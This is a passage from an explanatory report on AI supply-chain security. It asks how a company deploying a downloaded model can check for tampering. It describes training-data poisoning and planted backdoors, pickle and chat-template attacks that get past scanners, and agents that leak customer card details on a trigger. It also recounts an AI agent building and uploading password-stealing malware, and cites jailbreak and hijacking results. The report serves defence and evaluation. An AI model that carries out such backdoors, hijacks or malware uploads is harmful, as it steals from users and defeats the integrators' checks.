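Tan and colleagues designed their proposed gate to act on such records automatically. The supplier would sign each claim and attach it to the component's hash. The gate could then confirm that the claims are about the exact bytes it received, which would prevent an attacker from attaching a good model's records to a bad model.

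The gate is designed without assuming that most components will come with trustworthy records, so it can fall back on code scans and quarantine. Admitted components run with as few permissions as possible and with limited network access. For the refund agent, these restrictions might matter more than the records, since they would limit the damage if the gate admitted a bad component.

Their evaluation, which is still only planned, has three scenarios: a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They intend to measure the delay the gate causes, how often it stops harmless components, and whether staff can work out what to do next from its quarantine reports. They will also measure coverage, defined as the share of attack steps at which at least one of the gate's policies fires. A gate could score well on coverage and still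 make the wrong final decision, because a minor warning counts as much as a block.

The backdoor scenario will also be fairly easy for the gate, because the models in that scenario arrive with insufficient records of origin, which is reason enough to hold them. Including a backdoored model with complete, correctly signed records would be more informative.

### An honest signature on a poisoned model

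A supplier could release such a model without knowing it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and anyone can put text on the internet. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many malicious documents an attacker would need to plant in a model's training data to create a backdoor.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. Each training set also included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a fixed trigger phrase. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

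The researchers then gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough for any model to learn the backdoor reliably, but 250 were enough for models of every size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

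With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the other three. Any increase above 50 means the text is clearly degraded, so the backdoor worked in all four. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were closer together.

Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. This experiment is good evidence against that assumption, at least up to 13 billion parameters. But producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor could have. To make the refund agent pay out on a secret phrase, an attacker would have to teach the model to call the right tool with plausible details. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such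 as writing unsafe code. The backdoor would also have to survive the further training that suppliers give a model before release. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle for attackers is getting their documents into a training set.

Suppose an attacker did this to the refund company's model. The supplier could still list every data source accurately and sign both the list and the weights, and every signature would verify. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If someone later discovered the poisoned documents, the records would help integrators find which models were trained on that source and withdraw them.

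### Could a supplier prove how it trained a model?

One way to check a supplier's account is to repeat the work. Volunteers can do this for much ordinary software. Over 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a version of Linux, are reproducible, meaning that rebuilding them from source gives exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai tried to apply this standard to quantised models. Of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 contained suitable files. None of these recorded the software environment that produced the file, so none met their standard for an independent rebuild.

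Little information was missing. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one exactly. They then added a compiler setting and, for some models, a list of the precision used for each block of weights, and seven of the eight matched on an ordinary PC processor. Standardising the compiler setting had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested. Volunteers could therefore, with little effort, publish what the refund company needs to check a quantised file against the full-precision version. However, if that version already contained a backdoor, the rebuild would reproduce it.

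Reproducing the training itself is much harder. Quantisation uses calibration statistics, which the software computes by running the model over sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these for a small model, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new statistics changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantised file. A training run involves far more arithmetic, usually spread over many chips, and each rounding difference affects every later step. To make the run repeatable, the supplier would have to control the order of operations throughout, which can slow training. The checker would then need the full dataset and enough money to train the model again.

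A proof of training would reduce the checker's bill. The supplier saves copies of the model at intervals, together with the data used between them, and the checker reruns a random selection of these stretches. The saving depends on how much of the run a cheat would need to alter. If *m* of *N* stretches are false and the checker reruns *k* of them, the chance of missing them all is approximately

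(1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*.

With 10 false stretches among 10,000, the checker would have to rerun about 2,600 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The checker must also allow for honest rounding differences, so someone could cheat within that tolerance. Liu and Tsai had the same problem with quantised files. Their statistical test could detect random tampering above a certain level, but it missed a small, targeted edit. Cryptographic proofs could avoid both the reruns and the need to reveal the data, but generating one takes far more computation than the training it covers. No major supplier of open-weight models appears to publish a proof of training of either kind.

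Attested hardware moves the work to the supplier's machines. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. The integrator then only has to check the signature, although it must trust the chip's maker and the chip's security. The supplier has to use such hardware from the start, so it can't help with existing models. Kliukovkin describes Atlas, a research system that uses trusted hardware and public logs to cover a model's whole life cycle. CoSAI still lists combining model signing with this kind of hardware as future work.

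The refund company can realistically ask today for a pinned, fully signed release and enough information to rebuild the quantised file. Proof of training would also protect it against a supplier that lies about its data or scripts, but not against one that truthfully lists a dataset containing 250 poisoned documents.

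## What do file scans catch and miss?

Integrators can rarely prove how a supplier trained a model, but they can examine the files they receive. A file scan checks these files for signs of harm without running them. The signs it looks for depend on the file format, because some formats hold only numbers, while others hold instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

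Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk. It can save nearly all of a trained model, including its nested layers, settings and weights, with no extra work from the programmer. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, adopted pickle, and much of the field followed.

A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small interpreter inside Python runs them in order. Most are routine, such as creating a number or adding it to a list, but some import a Python function by name, and others call that function with arguments from the file. These calls might read weights into memory, but a malicious file can use them to run commands on the computer.

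Researchers have publicised this danger since 2011, yet pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure covers repositories of any age and the second covers only new ones, so suppliers seem to be moving away from pickle, but older models that people still download will probably keep it in use for years.

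### Formats that store numbers

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative. A tensor is a grid of numbers, and a model's weights are a collection of tensors. A safetensors file starts with a header listing each tensor's name, shape and position, followed by the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader has nothing to execute. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security site Malspark, the loader also rejects any file in which the listed tensors don't exactly fill the space after the header. An attacker therefore can't add a hidden program after the last tensor.

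GGUF, the format the refund company will probably use, is less strict. A GGUF file contains a header, a metadata table that includes the chat template, a table of tensors, some padding, and the weights, in that order. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts that the header and tables point to, so extra data after the last tensor doesn't affect how the model loads or behaves, and the user gets no warning of it.

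JFrog, a security company, distinguishes model file formats by when they can run code. Pickle files can run code when they are loaded, GGUF files only when the model makes a prediction, and TensorFlow's formats at either point. A scan that looks only for code that runs on loading would therefore miss code that runs when the model makes a prediction.

### The repository's scans

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each upload. An ordinary antivirus program compares the files with known malware. Picklescan looks for dangerous functions in pickle files, and scanners from Protect AI and JFrog cover a wider range of model formats. The overall label on a model's page is the most severe one any scanner gives, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

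A pickle scanner can work from a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. With a forbidden list, it flags any file that imports a listed function, so it misses dangerous functions that aren't on the list. With a permitted list, it flags any file that imports a function other than those models are known to need. This catches unfamiliar attacks but also flags harmless models with unusual requirements.

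The same choice arises when loading a model. By default, PyTorch uses a restricted loader that calls only permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the restricted loader would refuse. To load such a model, users have to turn the protection off, and sometimes a library does it for them. Flair, a library for processing text, disables the restricted loader because its own models need functions that the loader doesn't permit. One of those models has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner warned about it, and Kellas and colleagues established that it was harmless only by reading its operations and then the library's source code, which few users would do.

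PickleBall builds a separate allowlist for each library by analysing the library's code to find what its models need. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. That is good for security, but an integrator whose harmless model failed to load would be tempted to turn the tool off.

### When the scanner and the loader disagree

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not flagged as unsafe. Both contained code that would have connected the user's computer to an attacker's machine and let the attacker control it. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like tests of a technique than attempts to fool many people.

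Picklescan had missed the code partly because it read the files differently from the software that loads them. It looked for dangerous functions only in files it had first found to be valid. The loader makes no such check and carries out each instruction as it reads it, so it could run harmful instructions from a file that Picklescan had failed to analyse. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle such files.

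That fixed one disagreement, but others remained. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes uploading one malicious pickle file to Hugging Face under several names. Picklescan flagged it under some file extensions and classified it as "not a pickle" under others. Qin and colleagues later tried three open-source scanners on seven files that exploit differences between how scanners and loaders find the pickle data. No scanner analysed any of the files successfully.

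### How accurate are the scanners?

A scanner that fails to finish has not cleared the file, but published accuracy scores often omit these failures. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately. The researchers, who work at eBay, built 135 kinds of test file, 70 malicious and 65 harmless, and ran three open-source scanners on them.

| Scanner | Reached a verdict (of 135) | Malicious files caught (of 70) | Harmless files flagged (of 65) |
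|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 | 22 | 0 |
| Fickling | 110 | 60 | 50 |
| ModelAudit | 135 | 70 | 60 |

ModelScan reached no verdict on 48 of the 70 malicious files. It was right every time it did reach one, so it has a perfect score by the usual measures, but an integrator who treated "no verdict" as a pass would have let all 48 through. Holding every file that ModelScan flagged or failed to finish would have stopped all 70 malicious files and 20 harmless ones. On these files, that policy does much better than ModelAudit, which caught everything malicious but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless files. Adding the other scanners to ModelAudit and stopping whatever any of them flagged would have caught no more malicious files and removed no false alarms.

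The false alarm rates are high partly because many of the harmless files in Lan and colleagues' test used custom loading instructions of the kind a cautious scanner is designed to report. Real models are a fairer test of false alarms. Qin and colleagues ran scanners on about 700 pickle files from Hugging Face that they had inspected by hand and judged harmless. Picklescan flagged 177 of the 697 it could scan, or 25.4%. Fickling, which has a very short permitted list, flagged 99.6% of those it scanned. ModelScan flagged only 4.2%, but it couldn't scan about three in ten files.

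They also looked at Hugging Face's own labels. Of 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, the site had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function which attackers also use. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result. The researchers didn't inspect the files labelled "safe", so these figures are good evidence about false alarms but offer little evidence of how often the site's scanners miss malicious files.

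A scanner can't tell from a function's name alone whether a file is malicious, because the same function can rebuild a model or attack a computer. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, therefore examines how the file uses the function. It follows the loading instructions without carrying out the risky ones and discards the routine steps. In one malicious model, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two. A language model then assesses whether the remaining steps are consistent with rebuilding a model.

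In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught all the malicious ones and flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones over three runs. Even at that rate, most alarms in ordinary use would probably be false. If one pickle file in 10,000 were malicious, DITTO would raise about 70 false alarms for each real one, compared with about 2,500 for Picklescan. The perfect detection rate also covers only known attacks and ones the researchers designed themselves. DITTO relies on a language model for the final judgement, and an attacker who knew this might try to mislead the model. The test doesn't measure how well DITTO would resist such an attempt.

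### Chat templates pass the scans

A malicious chat template contains none of the things these scanners look for. It can change what a model does simply by adding text to the model's input, which is what every template does.

Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 models from seven families, but not the weights. When a user's question contained a chosen phrase, the altered template inserted a hidden instruction to give wrong but believable answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was about 90% with the original template and no phrase, and 15% with the altered template and the phrase. The altered template or the phrase alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the alteration.

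The wrong answers were fluent. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood, which was correct. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that run models. The results hardly changed, as expected, because each engine follows the template before the model receives any text.

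The researchers' agent experiments are closer to the refund company's situation. They gave a web-browsing agent an altered template and had it buy items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the payment form, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached the form, it sent nothing. These numbers are very small, but larger tests gave similar results for some models. In one standard set of agent tasks, two models followed the hidden instruction in 61% and 69% of cases, and a third did so in 19%. The third model often ran out of space for its reasoning or concentrated on the user's task, so its lower rate doesn't show that it recognised the attack.

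Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several altered GGUF models to Hugging Face, and the site's scans flagged none of them. They removed the models afterwards and reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally. Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers wrote their paper.

Templates should be easier to check than weights, because they are short, readable programs. An integrator can extract the template from a GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one the original developer published. The researchers note that organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so a repository that flagged every difference would raise many false alarms. False alarms are much less of a problem for the refund company, which has only one template to examine and could replace it with the developer's version. It should then repeat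 its ordinary tests, because the repackager's change may have corrected a mistake.

A repository could also scan for suspicious patterns, such as a template that searches the user's message for a specific phrase and then adds an instruction. Fogel and colleagues think that this scan would have caught their own templates but that a careful attacker could disguise the pattern. Reading every template may also be practical, because the GGUF files they counted on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 different templates. A small team could review those and then focus on new ones.

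### Malicious uploads in November 2026

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a program for stealing passwords and access keys, disguised as a small Llama model. The security researchers at JFrog who found it concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). They could tell because, fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine where it was made and published the agent's own access key and database password. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

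The first upload included malicious pickle files, which PyTorch's restricted loader blocks by default, and a template designed to run code, which up-to-date software blocks if it processes templates in a sandbox. It also included custom Python code, which runs whenever the user allows it. Five hours later, the same account published a second model without weights. It had no pickle file for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any real victim.

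Two days later, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders. By 27 November, people had downloaded them 2,428 times. The number of people affected could be much lower, because one person can download a model repeatedly.

One uploader had published two models with a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. The program would give an attacker remote control of the computer, but at first nothing in the model could start it. On 26 November, the uploader rewrote both chat templates so that the models would ask users to run a command that unpacked the program. The second uploader's models relied on the template alone. When a certain phrase appeared, the template inserted an instruction telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

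The change to the templates shows why a clean scan applies only to the version scanned. A company that had pinned an earlier version of either model would not have received the new template, but would still have had the hidden program on its disk. Düzgün warns that antivirus software can miss that program. The scanning tool can also rebuild a GGUF file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged, so the company does not have to recognise the malware to remove it. The rebuilt file would no longer match the supplier's signature, so the company would have to keep its own record of the change.

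The count of five malicious models in more than three million repositories is only a lower bound. It came from one tool that looked for particular signs in one file format on one day. The tool could not count models that Hugging Face had already taken down, such as those JFrog had reported two days before, and it might have missed a template that an uploader had disguised well enough. It also did not test the weights for planted behaviour. Protect AI's list of flagged models is far longer, mostly because it includes files that can run hidden code, whether or not anyone wrote them to do harm. Neither count gives the refund company the probability that its own download is malicious.

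### Would a person notice?

If scanners can't judge custom code reliably, an integrator might have someone read it. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, tested this with backdoors in model-definition code, which specifies the calculations a model performs. Their backdoor added a small step to one layer of the model:

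*h*′ = *h* + *T*(*x*) · *s*

Here *h* is the layer's normal output and *s* is a fixed set of numbers chosen to push the model towards some behaviour. *T*(*x*) is 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, the extra term is zero, so the model behaves as it did before. In one experiment, the trigger made a model that answers questions about images refuse every question in two test sets, while its accuracy without the trigger stayed the same.

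The researchers recruited 14 machine learning practitioners: ten doctoral students, a master's student and three people from industry. Each received a clean and a backdoored version of the code for two models. The backdoor made up 1 to 1.5% of each altered file. In the first phase, the participants had 15 minutes to choose which version of each model they preferred and explain why, and nobody mentioned backdoors. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored version of one model, and ten did so for the other. They gave reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features, and none of them raised a security concern.

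The researchers then told them that the files might contain a backdoor, described roughly how it would work, and gave them another five minutes. One participant found the backdoor in one model, but nobody found the backdoor in the other. Several marked harmless code as suspicious.

This is weak evidence about how often reviewers in general would succeed. With one success among 14 people, the true rate could be close to zero or as high as about a third, and Briglia and colleagues treat their results as qualitative. Most of the participants were students, and an experienced security auditor with a full day might do far better. In some ways, though, the task was easier than a real review. The participants had only four files to read, with a clean version of each for comparison, while a real reviewer might have to find the right file among hundreds. A quick read by a competent colleague therefore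 seems to be a weak safeguard, especially if they have no reason to be suspicious.

### What a safe format removes

Storing the weights as safetensors makes some of these attacks impossible and has no effect on others.

| Threat | If the weights are in safetensors |
|---|---|
| Instructions that run when software reads the weights | Removed |
| A program hidden after the last tensor | Removed, because the loader rejects the file |
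| Custom Python code supplied with the model | Remains if the integrator lets it run |
| An altered chat template | Remains, usually in a separate file |
| A flaw in the software that loads the model | Remains |
| Harmful behaviour learned in training | Remains |

Safetensors protects the integrator only if they load that version of the model. Suppliers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle version beside it, and repositories containing both had 1.7 billion downloads a month when Kellas and colleagues counted them. Refusing all pickle files is simpler than relying on a scanner to tell safe ones from unsafe ones, and is now practical for most new models.

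Flaws in the loading software are a smaller but real risk. Unit 42 found that some versions of three open-source libraries, published by Apple, Salesforce and NVIDIA, could run an attacker's code when they loaded a model file with malicious metadata. Updates can fix such flaws only after someone finds them, so an integrator should load new models in isolation as well as keep its libraries current.

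The refund company may do best to avoid the volunteer's GGUF file. It could download the developer's full-precision weights in safetensors, refuse any custom code, and make its own quantised copy with the developer's template. This would take some computing time, but the volunteer could no longer change the template or hide a program in the file. Any backdoor in the developer's weights would remain.

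## Can testing show that harmful behaviour is absent?

Once the refund company is satisfied with the model's files, it still has to find out what the model learned. The most direct way is to run the model and watch what it does.

### Kinds of behavioural test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-Bench Verified, for example, contains several hundred real faults from open-source software, and a model is scored on how many it fixes. Because every model gets the same tasks, benchmarks are good for comparing models. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a set of benchmarks to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the leading models.

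Public benchmarks can mislead, because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, said that its GLM-5.2 model was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 87.1% for Opus 4.8. On a benchmark that CAISI had written and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and was well below even the older Opus 4.6. The wider gap doesn't prove that the public answers were in GLM-5.2's training data, because the private tasks may suit the model less well.

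An acceptance test uses cases from the integrator's own work, such as the refund company's invented complaints. The company would probably learn more from this test than from any benchmark, because it runs the model with the company's own rules, tools and chat template.

Red teams, which may be people or programs, attack the model and adjust their approach according to how it responds. With agents, they often try hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email.

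Automated audits use language models as testers. One model writes scenarios and plays the customer, and another grades the conversations. This makes it easy to run thousands of tests, although the grader will make some mistakes.

All these methods are good at finding common failures on inputs like those tested. If the agent mishandles 1% of such complaints, 300 tests have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

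### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the company runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the company can rule out any rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate it can't rule out is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which is

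*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | About 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | About 3 |

An agent that passed 10,000 tests could therefore still fail 300 times a day if it handled a million calls daily. The true number might be far lower, but the tests can't show that. A single failure in the 10,000 would raise the limit to about 470 a day.

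Real tests usually provide weaker evidence than the formula suggests. If the company made its 10,000 complaints by rewording 100 originals, the evidence would be closer to that from 100 tests than from 10,000. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles. The invented complaints also have to resemble what real customers write. Finally, a model that can recognise a test might behave better during the test than in actual use.

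### The same limit in critical software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A common target for an aircraft's most critical systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish reliability that high.

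Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if someone starts with no other knowledge of a system, and it runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. The equivalent for separate tests is easy to calculate. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand, then after *n* clean tests the chance that the next *n* calls are also clean is

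(*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1),

which is just over a half. At a million calls a day, the refund agent would get through 10,000 calls in less than 15 minutes.

Engineers can add other evidence to test results, such as how carefully a team designed the software and how well its earlier products performed. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence could increase confidence only modestly, and someone who downloads a model from a stranger has very little of it.

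A wrong refund costs a little money, so the refund agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft. If the company can afford 300 wrong refunds a day, 10,000 well-chosen tests are reasonable evidence that ordinary mistakes are tolerable, but they are poor evidence about a rare failure that would do serious damage, such as sending out the customer database.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test can reveal more than whether the model passed. A model will usually pass on a question that has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study that chance, which they call the question's elicitation probability. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of questions rises predictably as the set grows, so they could extend the trend to much larger sets.

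Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions. If the method worked as well for the refund agent, 10,000 tests could support a forecast for ten million calls, or ten days of use.

This is a useful partial answer to the 3/*n* limit, but it requires the tester to specify the harmful behaviour in advance and to test with questions like those the model will receive once deployed. It also assumes that the worst untested questions continue the trend in the tested ones. That is plausible when a model becomes gradually more likely to give a harmful answer as questions approach a dangerous subject. A well-made backdoor may produce no such gradual increase, so tests without the trigger would show no trend to extend.

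### Why a planted trigger escapes the limit

The failure rate that tests estimate is an average over ordinary use. It can be written as

*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) · *f*(*x*),

where *q*(*x*) is the chance that a customer sends message *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the model fails on it. If hardly any customer would ever type the trigger, *q* is close to zero for that message, and the backdoor adds almost nothing to *p*. The attacker, however, sends the trigger on purpose, so the failure rate for the attacker's messages is *f*(trigger), which may be close to 1. The company could correctly conclude that fewer than 0.03% of ordinary calls will fail while the attacker succeeds every time.

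Testers cannot try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^5, or 10^25, sequences of five tokens. Trying them all at a million sequences a second would take more than 300 billion years. Packing many sequences into each message barely helps. Ten thousand messages of 1,000 tokens each contain about ten million five-token sequences, or one part in 10^18 of the total.

That count somewhat overstates the tester's difficulty, since an attacker is unlikely to choose the trigger at random. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained backdoors into web-browsing agents using two triggers of about 100 tokens, one of natural-looking text and one of random-looking codes. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, the natural-looking trigger activated the backdoor 98.2% of the time and the random-looking one 8.4%. Poisoning 25% of the examples raised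 the second figure to 59.0% but cut the agent's success at its tasks from 21.6% to 11.4%, which a tester might notice.

An attacker therefore has good reason to prefer natural language. Even if a tester knew that the trigger was three consecutive words from a list of 10,000 common ones, there would be 10^12 possibilities, and trying them all at one cent a test would cost $10 billion. A real tester would know less than that, because a trigger can also be a date, a writing style or a hidden element on a web page. Some tools instead try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's weights.

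### Backdoored agents that do their jobs

Boisvert and colleagues also tested agents in a setting much like the refund company's. They used the retail part of τ-Bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. They fine-tuned open-weight models on about 4,000 records of successful agent work, with some poisoned records mixed in. In the poisoned records, the agent sent the customer's details to an outside server after a certain piece of text appeared.

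The trigger worked 97.1% of the time with 100 poisoned records, about 1% of the time with 80, and never with 40. The backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so their scores did not reveal the backdoor.

Task success is a poor way to detect a backdoor, even if the trigger appears in a test. The agent can leak the customer's details and then finish the job properly, and a score based on the final result will count this as a success. An integrator should therefore examine every tool call in the test logs, including those from tasks that succeeded. In an experiment on a web-browsing benchmark, the trigger sent the agent to another website, which made it abandon its task. Those agents completed only 5% of their tasks, so that backdoor would be obvious if a test included the trigger. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose an action that doesn't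 interfere with the agent's work.

Improving the agent's score did not remove the backdoor either. The researchers further trained a backdoored model on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. Over three passes, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the trigger's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the trigger still worked more than 90% of the time.

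An integrator might even prefer a backdoored model to the original. In a variant of the attack, the researchers planted instructions in a tool used by a stronger "teacher" agent, whose work they recorded as training data. Fine-tuning a model on the resulting records raised its task success from 22.6% to 43.8%, and the planted instructions then worked in every trial. (The lower figure is for the model before any fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show whether clean records would have been better still.)

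The four specialised screening models the researchers tried missed many of the poisoned training records. On retail data the researchers had poisoned directly, the best model caught only 7.8% of the poisoned records. It also flagged 51.8% of clean records, mainly because customer service records naturally contain addresses and card numbers. Screening worked better on web-browsing data collected from poisoned pages, where one model caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms. That would still have let through about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, more than the 225 that had been enough to produce some effect in an earlier experiment.

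The team also tried a detector that compares a model's internal activity with its usual patterns. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless retail tasks, because the team's sample of normal activity didn't closely match the agent's actual work.

Most of the tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the researchers planted every backdoor themselves. Greater size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, though. With 200 poisoned records, the trigger worked 99.7% of the time in a 32-billion-parameter model and 47.0% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter model.

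### What government evaluators test

Government evaluators can spend far more on testing than the refund company can. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. On average, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals), that DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

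Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed either difference. They measure how well a model does the task its user sets, and an agent can do that task perfectly but still switch to a different one when a stranger's email tells it to. For the refund company, the hijacking result matters more than the jailbreak result, because its agent will read messages from people who want refunds and may try to hijack it to get them.

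GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, did much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, using the most effective one for each kind of malicious task and each place an attacker could hide an attack. None succeeded. CAISI then had a program develop new attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood these for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. Resisting the known attacks therefore didn't mean that the model was immune.

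The form of the question also affected the results for misuse. In a question-and-answer test, GLM-5.2 refused most requests for hacking help with an obviously malicious purpose. CAISI also gave it ten tasks in which it had to work as an agent to develop an attack on a known software flaw, without any malicious framing, and it refused none of them. An integrator who ran only the question-and-answer test would have overestimated how often the model refuses to help with hacking.

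Red teams find failures that fixed tests miss, partly because they can keep changing their attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An integrator with a limited budget could therefore start with attacks that have worked on a robust model.

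Even a government evaluation can depend on very few trials. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, tried ten times to break into a simulated company network and completed the whole attack once. If the evaluators had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of seeing no complete attack.

CAISI's most recent published evaluation of a Chinese model appears to be its September 2026 assessment of GLM-5.3. CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Using simple techniques, they got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their own simulated tests.

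These results mostly measure what a criminal could do with the model, which matters much more to governments than to a company deciding whether to let it issue refunds. The assessment of GLM-5.2 covers general ability, cyber skills, hijacking and refusals, but includes no test for planted triggers. A good result from CAISI is therefore little evidence that a model has no backdoor. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect."

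### Less secure code for some customers

A model can also behave worse in a particular context without anyone having planted a trigger. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a possible example. CrowdStrike gave the full DeepSeek-R1 model 50 coding tasks, each in 121 versions that differed only in the description of who or what the code was for. It ran each version five times, for 30,250 responses in all, and had another language model grade the code's security.

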